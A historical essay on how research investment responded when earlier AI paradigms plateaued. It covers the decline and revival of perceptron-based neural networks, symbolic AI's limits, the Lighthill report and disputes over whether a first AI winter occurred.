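# What happened to research investment after past AI and computing paradigms plateaued

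## The question, and how research investment is measured

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) tends to concentrate on one technical approach at a time. Since the late 2010s that approach has been the transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Earlier approaches also dominated for a while and then stopped improving. The money and people behind them sometimes left the field, sometimes stayed put and sometimes moved to the next approach. Anyone forecasting AI therefore has to ask whether research investment would fall, hold steady or move elsewhere if transformer-based AI stopped improving too, and how long a successor would take to arrive.

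The question is conditional, because no such plateau is visible in December 2026. Transformer-based systems are still improving fast. In 2024, people in the industry reported slowing returns from ever larger initial training runs, but developers had other ways to improve the systems.

The answer makes a large difference to forecasts. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes a two-decade slump that followed the collapse of an AI boom in the late 1980s. A slump that long after a plateau would delay later advances by many years. But if money and people moved to a working alternative within a year or two, the same plateau might barely show in the long-run record. Forecasters have only a handful of past episodes to judge from, and historians disagree about the facts of some of them. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories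 of AI while studying past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and found that the histories differed even on whether the mid-1970s were a bust or the start of a boom.

### Plateaus, successors and lulls

A paradigm is a technical approach that most of a field's researchers use and most of its money supports at a given time. It has plateaued when additional research investment yields much less improvement than before on the measures people in the field care about, even if some improvement continues. Research investment includes money, people and computing power, whether governments, firms or investors supply them. Whether a paradigm has plateaued can depend on the measure chosen. For example, a program may get no better at understanding language in general while becoming cheaper to run and more useful to the firms that bought it.

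A successor is the approach that later takes over the paradigm's main tasks, funding and researchers. The succession lag is the number of years from when the plateau is recognized to when the successor becomes the main recipient of the field's funding and researchers. It measures how long the successor takes to become dominant, not how long it takes to invent. Neural networks, for example, date from the 1950s but did not become the leading approach to AI until the 2010s.

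Neither the start nor the end of the lag has a precise date. Individuals usually voice doubts well before funders act on them. In a 1984 panel discussion, published as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described deep unease among experienced researchers about inflated expectations. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, did not give up its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle until the end of 1987. Counting from McDermott's warning instead of DARPA's decision makes any succession lag about three years longer.

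A lull is a sustained fall, after a plateau, in total research investment or in the rate of progress. Either can fall without the other, since funders may spend more than ever while results slow, or spend less while a small group makes a discovery that matters later. In a redirection, investment moves from one approach to another while the total holds steady or grows.

### Where the money can go

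Total investment may fall if funders conclude that the approach has failed, see nothing else that looks ready, and spend their money outside the field. People usually mean this outcome when they speak of an AI winter, a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI. In 1984 McDermott described such a worst case, which he thought unlikely, in which startups fail, large companies lose interest and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI.

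Investment may also stay in the old approach, because researchers have skills, equipment and students tied to it and small gains may still be worth funding. Universities are especially slow to move. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports no evidence that established AI faculty left in large numbers after the 1980s boom collapsed, though grants became harder to get and there were fewer openings for graduate students.

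When the successor to a paradigm is nearly ready, funders can move money to it. Whether that counts as redirection or a fall in investment depends on how the field is defined. When DARPA lost faith in its AI programme at the end of the 1980s, it shifted its computing research towards high-performance numerical work such as weather modelling. This shift appears as a loss in AI budgets but as redirection within computing budgets as a whole.

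The remaining possibility is that investment rises because each gain now costs more. Total spending is the number of improvements funders buy multiplied by the cost of each. Suppose a plateau makes a given improvement ten times as expensive. Spending more than triples if funders then buy a third as many improvements, but halves if they buy a twentieth as many. Economists call demand inelastic when a price rise leads buyers to spend more in total. Rivalry between firms or states makes demand more inelastic, because even a small lead may be worth a great deal to them. When demand is inelastic, an observer who looked only at spending would mistake a plateau for a healthy period.

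AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) proposes in *Implications for AI Research* that a boom can end in disillusionment, when the technology fails to meet expectations; realism, when enthusiasm falls slowly to a sensible level; or what he calls explosion, when the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. His scheme concerns expectations, whereas a plateau concerns returns to effort, so investors can lose patience while a technology is still improving, and a plateau need not lead to a bust.

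### The approaches behind the cases

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and uses hand-written rules to draw conclusions from them. It dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s. Its best-known commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem, such as diagnosing blood infections. Engineers interviewed the specialists, wrote down rules, tested them on sample cases and corrected the ones that led to errors. People could inspect the rules but had to write and maintain every one, and the programs became unreliable near the limits of what the rules covered.

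A neural network is made of simple connected units instead of such rules. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a result. Training presents the network with examples and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce its errors. Early machines such as the perceptron of the late 1950s had a single layer of adjustable connections, which severely limited the patterns they could recognise.

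Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. The extra layers remove the perceptron's limits but make it harder to work out how to adjust connections in the middle of the network, far from the output. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, solves this by working backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. The method needs a lot of data and computing power. Deep learning became dominant only in the mid-2010s, after a deep network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

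Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. For each word in a passage, it calculates how much weight to give the other words, a mechanism called attention. During training it does this for the whole passage in parallel, which suits chips that carry out many calculations at once and so makes very large models practical. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training such a model. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the training process adjusts its connection strengths to reduce its errors. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions or works through problems.

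### Counting money and people

Measures of research investment based on government budgets depend heavily on what the compiler includes. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US support for computing, gives federal spending on AI research from 1984 to 1988 with and without Strategic Computing, a large DARPA programme that began in 1983. Including the programme nearly doubles the 1984 total, from $57 million to $106 million. Between 1987 and 1988, federal funding fell from $165 million to $159 million without the programme, but rose from $257 million to $274 million with it. The council calls the budget categories for such programmes somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

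Inflation distorts comparisons over longer periods. DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for its basic AI research, fell 37 per cent, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. US consumer prices rose by about 15 per cent over the same years, so the budget lost about 45 per cent of its purchasing power. Even the adjusted figure is a poor measure of AI funding, because the budget also covered microelectronics and DARPA spread other AI money across programmes with military applications, one of which received roughly $60 million in 1995.

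Changes in terminology also make research activity harder to measure. McDermott's worst case included researchers hurriedly renaming their projects, and some did. In the 1980s people called almost any software that automated a complex process by applying rules an expert system; in the 1990s, Haigh writes, vendors sold the same basic idea as "business logic". A count of expert-system projects therefore exaggerates how much of the work stopped. Renaming can also happen without a bust. In September 2026 an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that it left existing legal definitions unchanged. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used the old term. A keyword search of federal documents from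 that autumn could show a drop in AI activity when only the vocabulary had changed.

The meaning of "AI" has also changed. The leading AI textbooks of the 1980s left out neural networks, and neural network researchers worked for decades under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition. "AI" has only recently come to mean mainly deep learning. Organisations also applied the label differently. In the 1970s, DARPA classed its speech recognition programme as AI, but IBM did not class its own that way. A statistical series that follows the label from 1985 to 2025 therefore counts mostly symbolic work at the start and mostly neural networks at the end. To show one replacing the other, a researcher has to track the methods, whatever their users called them.

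Conference attendance figures are easy to find but can mislead as a measure of research investment. The 1988 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had 5,588 paid attendees. According to Clancey and Mazzetti, in *AAAI News*, research scientists made up 14 per cent of them and deans, professors and teachers another 8 per cent, although some attendees left the question blank. A further 1,731 people came to staff the exhibitors' stands. Attendance at such a meeting could halve without any researcher leaving the field, so the steep fall in AI conference attendance after 1986 does not by itself show that researchers left. Researchers also spread out from two dominant general conferences to about a dozen specialised ones by the early 2010s. More recently, online attendance has made figures harder to compare across years. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at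 major artificial intelligence conferences* attributes a spike at one large machine-learning conference in 2021 to the virtual format.

Membership figures for learned societies include more people than the big laboratories employed. Haigh uses them in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) to dispute the idea of a broad AI winter in the 1970s. But membership is better evidence of interest than of jobs or grants, because a year's regular membership of AAAI cost only $25 in the late 1980s, and many members of such societies worked in other fields and merely thought AI might be useful to them.

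A doctorate takes years to complete, so the number of dissertations responds slowly to changes in funding. A student who starts in a boom may finish in a bust, so the number can keep rising for several years after the money has gone.

Counts of papers respond faster, but they depend on the method used to identify relevant papers. Senator found 19 applications in the expert-systems category at AAAI's 1983 conference, but only six had the word "expert" in the title, so a title search for that word would have missed two-thirds of them. Title searches do pick up sudden changes in attention, although they don't measure what the work cost. Papers with large language models in their titles went from two at the 2023 conference to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

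Patent counts can move in the opposite direction to research funding. According to the National Research Council, annual US patents in AI and related areas grew from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although the AI winter set in during those years. Part of the growth reflected the spread of AI techniques into commercial products, and part came from changes in the patent office's rules on algorithms, which were unrelated to the amount of research being done.

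Private money is now the largest component of AI investment and perhaps the hardest to compare over time. Senator gives a typical estimate of around $1 billion for commercial investment in expert systems in 1985, and cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, for corporate investment of more than $252 billion across all of AI in 2024. Consumer prices roughly tripled in between, so the increase after inflation is more than eightyfold. However, the 1985 figure covers only one branch of AI, and neither figure separates research from building and selling products.

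All these series depend on who kept the records. DARPA, known in the 1960s as ARPA, gave most of its early AI money to a few laboratories, above all those at MIT and Stanford. Their members later gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs, so a cut that hurt them could be recorded as a cut to the whole field. The National Research Council acknowledges that its account of AI relies largely on published material and interviews with leaders of research centres, and draws little on the funding agencies' files. English-language histories also deal mostly with the United States and Britain. Haigh notes that in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, during the American AI winter.

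## The perceptron and early neural networks, 1958 to 1989

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, led the team that built the perceptron, the first important neural network machine. By the end of the 1960s most of those who had followed him into neural networks had moved to other work, and the approach became popular again only in the second half of the 1980s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the decline and the revival, partly from interviews with the researchers and funding officials involved.

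### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I, filled a room and had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Fixed, largely random wiring connected the sensors to 512 intermediate units, and adjustable connections led from those to eight output units. A motor-driven dial set the strength, or weight, of each adjustable connection.

An output unit produces 1 if the weighted sum of its incoming signals reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. During training, someone shows the machine a pattern and compares the output o with the correct answer t. Each weight then changes by η(t − o)v, where v is the signal on that connection and η is a small fixed step. If the output is correct, the weights stay the same. If the output is 0 when it should be 1, the weights on the active inputs increase, and in the opposite case they decrease.

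Suppose the threshold is 1 and a unit has two active inputs with weights of 0.3 and 0.4. The sum is 0.7, so the output is 0. If the right answer is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.2, the weights become 0.5 and 0.6, the sum becomes 1.1, and the unit now classifies that pattern correctly.

Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that if any setting of the weights solves a classification task, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps. The theorem does not help with tasks that no setting can solve, and the simplest of those needs only two inputs. The function exclusive-or, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. To compute it, a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

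- For inputs 0 and 0 the output must be 0, so θ must be greater than 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0 the output must be 1, so w₁ must be at least θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1 the output must be 1, so w₂ must be at least θ.
- For inputs 1 and 1 the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ must be less than θ.

The second and third conditions make w₁ + w₂ at least 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is more than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights meets all four conditions, so training cannot produce one.

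One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and input weights of 1, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The two inputs also connect directly to the output unit, each with a weight of 1, and the output threshold is 0.5. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and switches on. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. The Mark I had intermediate units, but training could not change their wiring, so a useful combination was available only if the wiring happened to contain it.

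### Why nobody could train several layers

Engineers knew this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used XOR in a review to illustrate the limits of a single layer. Hawkins noted that several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate ones.

The perceptron rule cannot train hidden units because it needs a correct answer for every unit it adjusts, and training examples provide one only for the output units. When the output is wrong, the example doesn't show which hidden unit should have behaved differently. The all-or-nothing threshold also makes training harder, because a small change to an early weight usually leaves the output the same, with no indication of whether the change was in the right direction.

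Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, worked for several years on training networks with more than one adjustable layer. In 1960 he and his student Marcian Hoff had devised another rule for a single layer, which makes corrections in proportion to the error measured before the threshold is applied. For two adjustable layers they tried a rule of least disturbance, which changed as few first-layer units as possible, choosing those easiest to change, and adjusted the second layer only if that failed. It worked in small experiments, but they never found a general method. Widrow later told Olazaran that they had tried again and again.

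Rosenblatt also acknowledged the problem, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved questions that included how to train the earlier connections efficiently. He was even more pessimistic about separating a figure from its background. The simple perceptron grouped images by how many sensors they had in common, regardless of shape, so it treated a square in a new part of the grid as a new object.

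A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research laboratory in California, built Minos, the largest neural network machine of the period, with 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test, which ended when the slide projector broke, the group trained it on 75 images of military map symbols in 15 categories. After 75 passes through the set, it still made about five errors per pass on those same images.

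### The Navy's money and ARPA's

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the Mark I and presented the project to the press in Washington in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. The program Rosenblatt demonstrated that month, in a simulation on an IBM computer, could tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field with 97% accuracy.

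The publicity was out of proportion to the budget. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR for about three decades, recalled that ONR could give $40,000 or $50,000 where ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. ARPA funded symbolic AI and, by an estimate Olazaran cites, provided about 75 per cent of all US AI funding in the ten years from 1964. The money also bought access to computers. The SRI group, which the Army funded from 1960, had no digital computer for simulations until June 1964.

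Accounts of Rosenblatt's research funding conflict. Richard O'Brien, who headed his division at Cornell University, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the 1970 defence budget that required military research to have a direct military use. Denicoff remembered him failing to attract larger sums well before the amendment. Both may be right, since Rosenblatt also ran projects on memory in rats and on detecting planets around other stars, and could have held several grants at once. ARPA never funded the large perceptron he wanted to build.

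### Three responses to the plateau

Widrow's group left the field around 1965 but kept using its best idea. A single unit without the threshold makes an excellent adaptive filter, a device that tunes itself to remove unwanted signals. Widrow used it in antennas that reduced their own sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. Engineers at Bell Laboratories put adaptive filters into modems and, later, into equipment that cancels echoes on long-distance telephone lines. Widrow would count as having given up in a history of AI, but he had moved from a stalled project to a very successful one in signal processing.

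The SRI group is one of the clearest cases of redirection in the history of AI, because many of the same people stayed in the same building but took up a new method with a new funder. When the Army money ran out in 1966, the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of the MIT symbolic AI researcher Marvin Minsky, to teach it Lisp, the programming language of symbolic AI. It then proposed a mobile robot, Shakey, that would plan its movements using an internal model of the room. Charles Rosen, who led the effort, said it took a year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

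Rosenblatt continued to work on perceptrons, spending his last years on Tobermory, which was intended to see, hear and speak. He died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

### What the 1969 book did

The usual explanation for the decline is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert. In a typical version, The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* says that most researchers neglected neural networks and turned to AI after the two men pointed out that a one-layer perceptron could not compute a simple logical function.

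The book went well beyond XOR. Minsky and Papert assumed that each intermediate unit receives signals from only a small part of the image, since otherwise one unit could do the whole computation, and asked what the output unit could compute by weighing the intermediate units' outputs. They proved that at least one intermediate unit must receive signals from every point in the image to decide whether the number of lit points is odd or even. They also proved that the number of points some unit must cover to decide whether a figure is all in one piece grows without limit as the image grows. Building a larger machine of the same kind would therefore not help, whereas a short program on an ordinary computer could do both tasks easily.

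David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970 that people also cannot judge at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. His stronger objection was that the proofs covered only the simplest perceptron, which its supporters had always regarded as a first step. On networks with several trainable layers, the book offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension would be sterile.

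The dates do not support the usual explanation that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) caused the decline of neural network research. Widrow and the SRI group had left the field three or four years before the book appeared, for reasons they had already published. Nils Nilsson of SRI wrote in 1965 that no efficient training procedure was known for layered machines. Growth in federal science funding had also slowed from about 1965. Olazaran therefore treats the book as the last contributor to a decline that was already well under way.

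Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to that decline before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Minsky published objections to perceptrons in 1961, argued with Rosenblatt at conferences and consulted for SRI. He and Papert began work on the book around 1963. Papert insisted in *The Scientist* that they had meant only to clarify what neural networks could do, but in 1988 he wrote that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that part of the motive was to stop money and effort being wasted on such machines.

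The book probably kept more people from entering the field in the 1970s than it drove out in the 1960s. Minsky boasted in 1981 that it had put a stop to a literature of several thousand papers, and Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, complained of Minsky and Papert's hostility to his results. Much of this testimony comes from people who had taken sides and were recalling events from memory, in some cases more than twenty years later. The technical complaints of 1961 to 1965 are firmer evidence because people wrote them down at the time.

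### The 1970s, outside AI

Research continued on a small scale. In Europe, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve fibres growing from one sheet of cells to another form an orderly map. Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States studied associative memory, in which a network recovers a whole stored pattern from a fragment. Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari worked on neural networks in Japan. Most of this work was in neuroscience or psychology, and Europe's share of it was much larger than in the 1960s.

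Neural network research also continued in engineering schools. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that researchers there had long thought of pattern recognition as its own field and did not need the approval of AI laboratories. The lull was therefore deeper in AI than in the study of neural networks as a whole. But the remaining researchers were scattered, and Anderson recalled that people were doing much the same work without knowing it. In 1979 he and Geoffrey Hinton, a young British researcher, organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California, to bring them together. A group formed at the University of California, San Diego, in 1981, and its members made several of the advances that followed.

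### Hopfield, the Boltzmann machine and back-propagation

In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, described a network in which every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions. He took the mathematics from models of magnetic materials, where each atom tends to line up with the field its neighbours produce. The network has a quantity analogous to energy,

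E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼoᵢoⱼ + Σ θᵢoᵢ,

where o is the output of each unit, and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units. Whenever a unit changes state according to its threshold rule, E cannot rise, so the network must eventually settle. If the weights place stored patterns at low points of E, a damaged pattern will often settle into the complete one. Capacity was small: a network of 100 units could hold about 15 patterns. For physicists, though, the mathematics was familiar and the behaviour was provable.

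Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski heard Hopfield speak at a meeting in Rochester, New York, in about 1982. They later developed the Boltzmann machine with David Ackley. It adds hidden units and controlled randomness, so the network can escape poor low points. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the trainer holds the inputs and outputs at their correct values, lets the hidden units settle, and strengthens connections between units that are on together. In the second, the trainer holds only the inputs and weakens such connections. Once the network behaves the same way in both phases, the changes cancel out. The Boltzmann machine was the first answer from neural network researchers to the 1969 challenge about training several layers, but it was extremely slow.

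Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in 1986, was more practical. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small, calculable change in the output. The method requires this smoothness to trace the output error back to individual weights.

Backpropagation still needed a great deal of repetition. Rumelhart and his colleagues trained a small network to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs was on. It needed 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 in all. They counted this as a success, but Minsky and Papert said in the 1988 edition of their book that they could not tell whether the result was good or bad. The Minos test had stopped after 5,625 presentations. As computing became cheaper, methods that needed more repetition became workable.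 Minsky told Olazaran that efficient learning had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, but that by the late 1980s a million was "not so bad".

The size of the networks had changed less. NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986 to pronounce English text, had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and about 18,000 connections, less than three times as many as Minos. After about 12 hours of training on a minicomputer, it pronounced 95 per cent of its training text correctly, and 78 per cent of new text from the same speaker. A commercial system based on hand-written rules performed better, but had taken many years to develop. The comparison with Minos suggests that the lack of a training method and the computing time needed for repeated training held the field back more than limits on the number of weights engineers could build.

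### People first, then money

Attendance at the main neural network meetings rose from 60 in 1985 to 160 in 1986, when the organisers ran out of room, then to 1,500 in 1987 and 2,200 in 1988. Not everyone there was a researcher, as companies were selling products at the 1987 meeting. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990 and found that three-quarters had entered the field since 1984. About 34 per cent came from electrical engineering, 19 per cent from the physical sciences and 18 per cent from computer science. Most of the people in the revival thus came from outside computer science, and far fewer were converts from symbolic AI.

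Hopfield's standing among physicists helped draw researchers into the field. The textbook author Robert Hecht-Nielsen estimated that Hopfield and his early converts had brought in about a third of the field by the start of 1986. Olazaran argues that the influx followed the technical advances and did not cause them. The order of events supports this, since entry into the field peaked in 1986 and 1987, after Hopfield's network and the Boltzmann machine had appeared.

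Large grants came last. In 1986 a team under Rumelhart and James McClelland sent a report to DARPA (formerly ARPA) and later to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research. The report argued that neural networks had been underfunded for at least a decade and asked the agencies to shift money to them. In October 1987 DARPA began its own study, directed by Widrow, who had returned to the field after about twenty years. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months.

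That is about $14 million a year, compared with the $49 million a year in the proposal. It is also only about 5 per cent of federal AI spending in 1988, by the National Research Council's broader count. DARPA was also hedging, since one of the programme's three aims was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established methods. By 1989 the NSF, ONR, the Air Force, NASA and the European Community had programmes too.

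### A fast switch and a slow return

The move to symbolic AI was quick. The succession lag was at most a few years if Rosenblatt's 1962 list marks the recognition of the plateau, and close to zero if the departures of 1965 and 1966 mark it. ARPA was already paying for large symbolic AI laboratories with their own computers and students, so neither funders nor researchers such as those at SRI had to wait for a successor.

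The return to neural networks took far longer. Back-propagation came 20 years after SRI's departure and 17 years after Minsky and Papert's book, and even then neural networks had regained only a small share of the money. By a strict measure, the shift from symbolic AI back to neural networks took roughly 25 years, from the fall of expert systems at the end of the 1980s to the mid-2010s. Neural networks lost favour again during that period.

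More money in the 1960s might have shortened the wait, but the officials who had funded Rosenblatt doubted it. Marshall Yovits, who ran ONR's support for the perceptron, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. Denicoff said that large sums do not always make the difference. Both were defending their own decisions, but Widrow tried for years to train a second layer and failed, which gives their view some support.

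## Symbolic AI in the 1970s: whether funding really collapsed

Symbolic AI received most of ARPA's AI funding in the 1960s and attracted converts such as the SRI group. By the early 1970s, it too had plateaued. Britain cut funding deeply, but the evidence for a general collapse in the United States is much weaker. The usual account nevertheless describes a first AI winter from 1974 to 1980, which began when funders lost patience.

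### Why the programs did not scale

Most early symbolic programs solved problems by search. They listed the moves available in the starting situation, worked out where each one led, and repeated this until they reached the goal. If every situation offers b moves and the solution takes d steps, there are bᵈ sequences to examine.

If a robot can choose among 10 actions at each step, there are 1,000 possible plans of three steps, a million of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. A computer that checks a million plans a second gets through the six-step plans in one second, but needs more than 11 days for the twelve-step ones. A computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time.

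The main defence was the heuristic, a rule of thumb that discards unpromising moves. If a heuristic leaves only two of the robot's 10 actions at each step, the number of twelve-step plans falls from a trillion to 4,096. But people have to supply the rule from experience of the problem, and a good rule for chess doesn't help in chemistry. Chess programs of the early 1970s looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had devised. They played about as well as an English county club player.

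Theorists soon gave a more general reason for pessimism. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity and found that many of their central problems were "NP-complete" or worse. No known method solves every case of such a problem without the running time becoming impractically long as the cases get larger.

SHRDLU, the most admired program of the period, avoided combinatorial explosion by working only in a tiny world. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT for his doctoral thesis, published in 1972. It held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table. It carried out commands to stack blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what was on the table now or had been there earlier.

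The program succeeded largely because its world was small. "Put the pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on the block and should go into the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. A program with a complete record of a few objects can check which reading fits. No such record exists for ordinary conversation, which involves an enormous number of objects, facts and possible readings. Even the conversation about blocks was slow on a large computer.

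Researchers recognised the plateau gradually. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. When Danny Hillis, who later became a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, he found it in "explosive growth". By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

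### New rules in Washington

The Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a direct military use, became law on 19 November 1969, during the Vietnam War, when many Americans worried about the military's influence over university science. As a result, the Defense Department transferred several of its basic computing programmes to the National Science Foundation. Haigh dates the law to 1973, just before the supposed AI winter, but the National Research Council gives the 1969 date and cites the statute number. The earlier date makes it harder to blame the amendment for a sudden collapse in 1974.

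Lawrence Roberts, who became head of ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI a separate budget line. Until then, much of the money for AI had come through larger projects. MIT's Project MAC, a scheme for sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Roberts's office had to justify the separate line to the Defense Department and Congress, so it began to demand interim reports and tangible results. It still started large projects, including a five-year programme on speech understanding in 1971.

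A second shift came in the mid-1970s. The Defense Department set up the American Study Group, a panel that included several leading AI researchers, to assess DARPA's AI work. The panel's findings informed George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, who later became DARPA's director. DARPA then moved money from robotics to research tied to particular military missions. SRI suffered most because it had committed itself to robots after leaving neural networks. It had now lost funding for its main line of work twice in about ten years.

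### Lighthill and Edinburgh

British AI depended heavily on the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science, and was concentrated at Edinburgh. In 1966 a large SRC grant brought together three founders there: Donald Michie, who wanted to build intelligent robots, and Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who wanted to use computers to understand the mind. They disagreed about the purpose of the field and got on badly. Gregory left in 1970. Howe, who took over Gregory's group, attributes the SRC's decision to review the field to this conflict (*Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, 2007). Edinburgh was also pressing for an expensive American computer.

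In September 1971, Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council (SRC), approached the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill about surveying AI research. Lighthill was an authority on fluid dynamics and had never worked in AI. He finished the survey in July 1972, and the SRC published it with four replies early the next year as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote in his critical *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the survey was meant to help the council decide which AI funding requests to support.

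Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and the mind. Category B, for "bridge" or "building robots", lay between them and covered general problem solving, hand-eye machines and programs such as SHRDLU. He found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C. He thought the results in B were so poor that he doubted whether AI was a single field. He singled out the failure to appreciate the combinatorial explosion as the cause. He admired Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU but expected its methods to fail in any much wider world.

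Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected that the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for basic research. He argued that this work aimed to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that work in the other two categories could hardly flourish without it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill.

Historians differ on how strongly the SRC influenced Lighthill's report. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, a study based on Lighthill's and Michie's papers, concludes that the council gave the supposedly independent review a "preliminary steer". The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) relies on Agar and calls the steer quite strong. Haigh, who also cites Agar, goes further, writing that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's Edinburgh laboratory. Lighthill's own views also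 made the verdict likely, since he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. If the SRC already wanted to cut Edinburgh's funding, the case is weaker evidence of how funders respond to a technical plateau, because quarrels in the department and the cost of a computer also influenced the decision.

The damage at Edinburgh was considerable in any case. The university reorganised AI in 1974, moving Michie into a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). The number rose to 15 after 1983, when the government began the Alvey Programme, a national effort in information technology.

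The figure of four somewhat overstates the loss. It leaves out Michie's unit, and in the same year Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin moved to the computer science department, where they kept working on the theory of computation. Useful research also continued while funding was low. Freddy II, a robot that could pick out the parts of a toy from a heap and assemble them, ran until 1976. David Warren and his colleagues built an efficient version of the logic programming language Prolog. Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped to revive neural networks, wrote his 1977 doctoral thesis there under Longuet-Higgins.

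Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish. But that year Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI for the research council and recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had supported Lighthill in 1973, so his view that the department needed rebuilding carries some weight.

### Whether there was a winter in America

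Alan Bundy joined Edinburgh in 1971 and later gave a talk about his memories of the period, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Bundy, 2019). The talk's summary says the Lighthill report drastically reduced AI funding across the world. The National Research Council links the report to the Pentagon's decision to set up its panel, but Saul Amarel, a leading American AI researcher, said "it didn't affect this country".

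Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by roughly 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report and 23 per cent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

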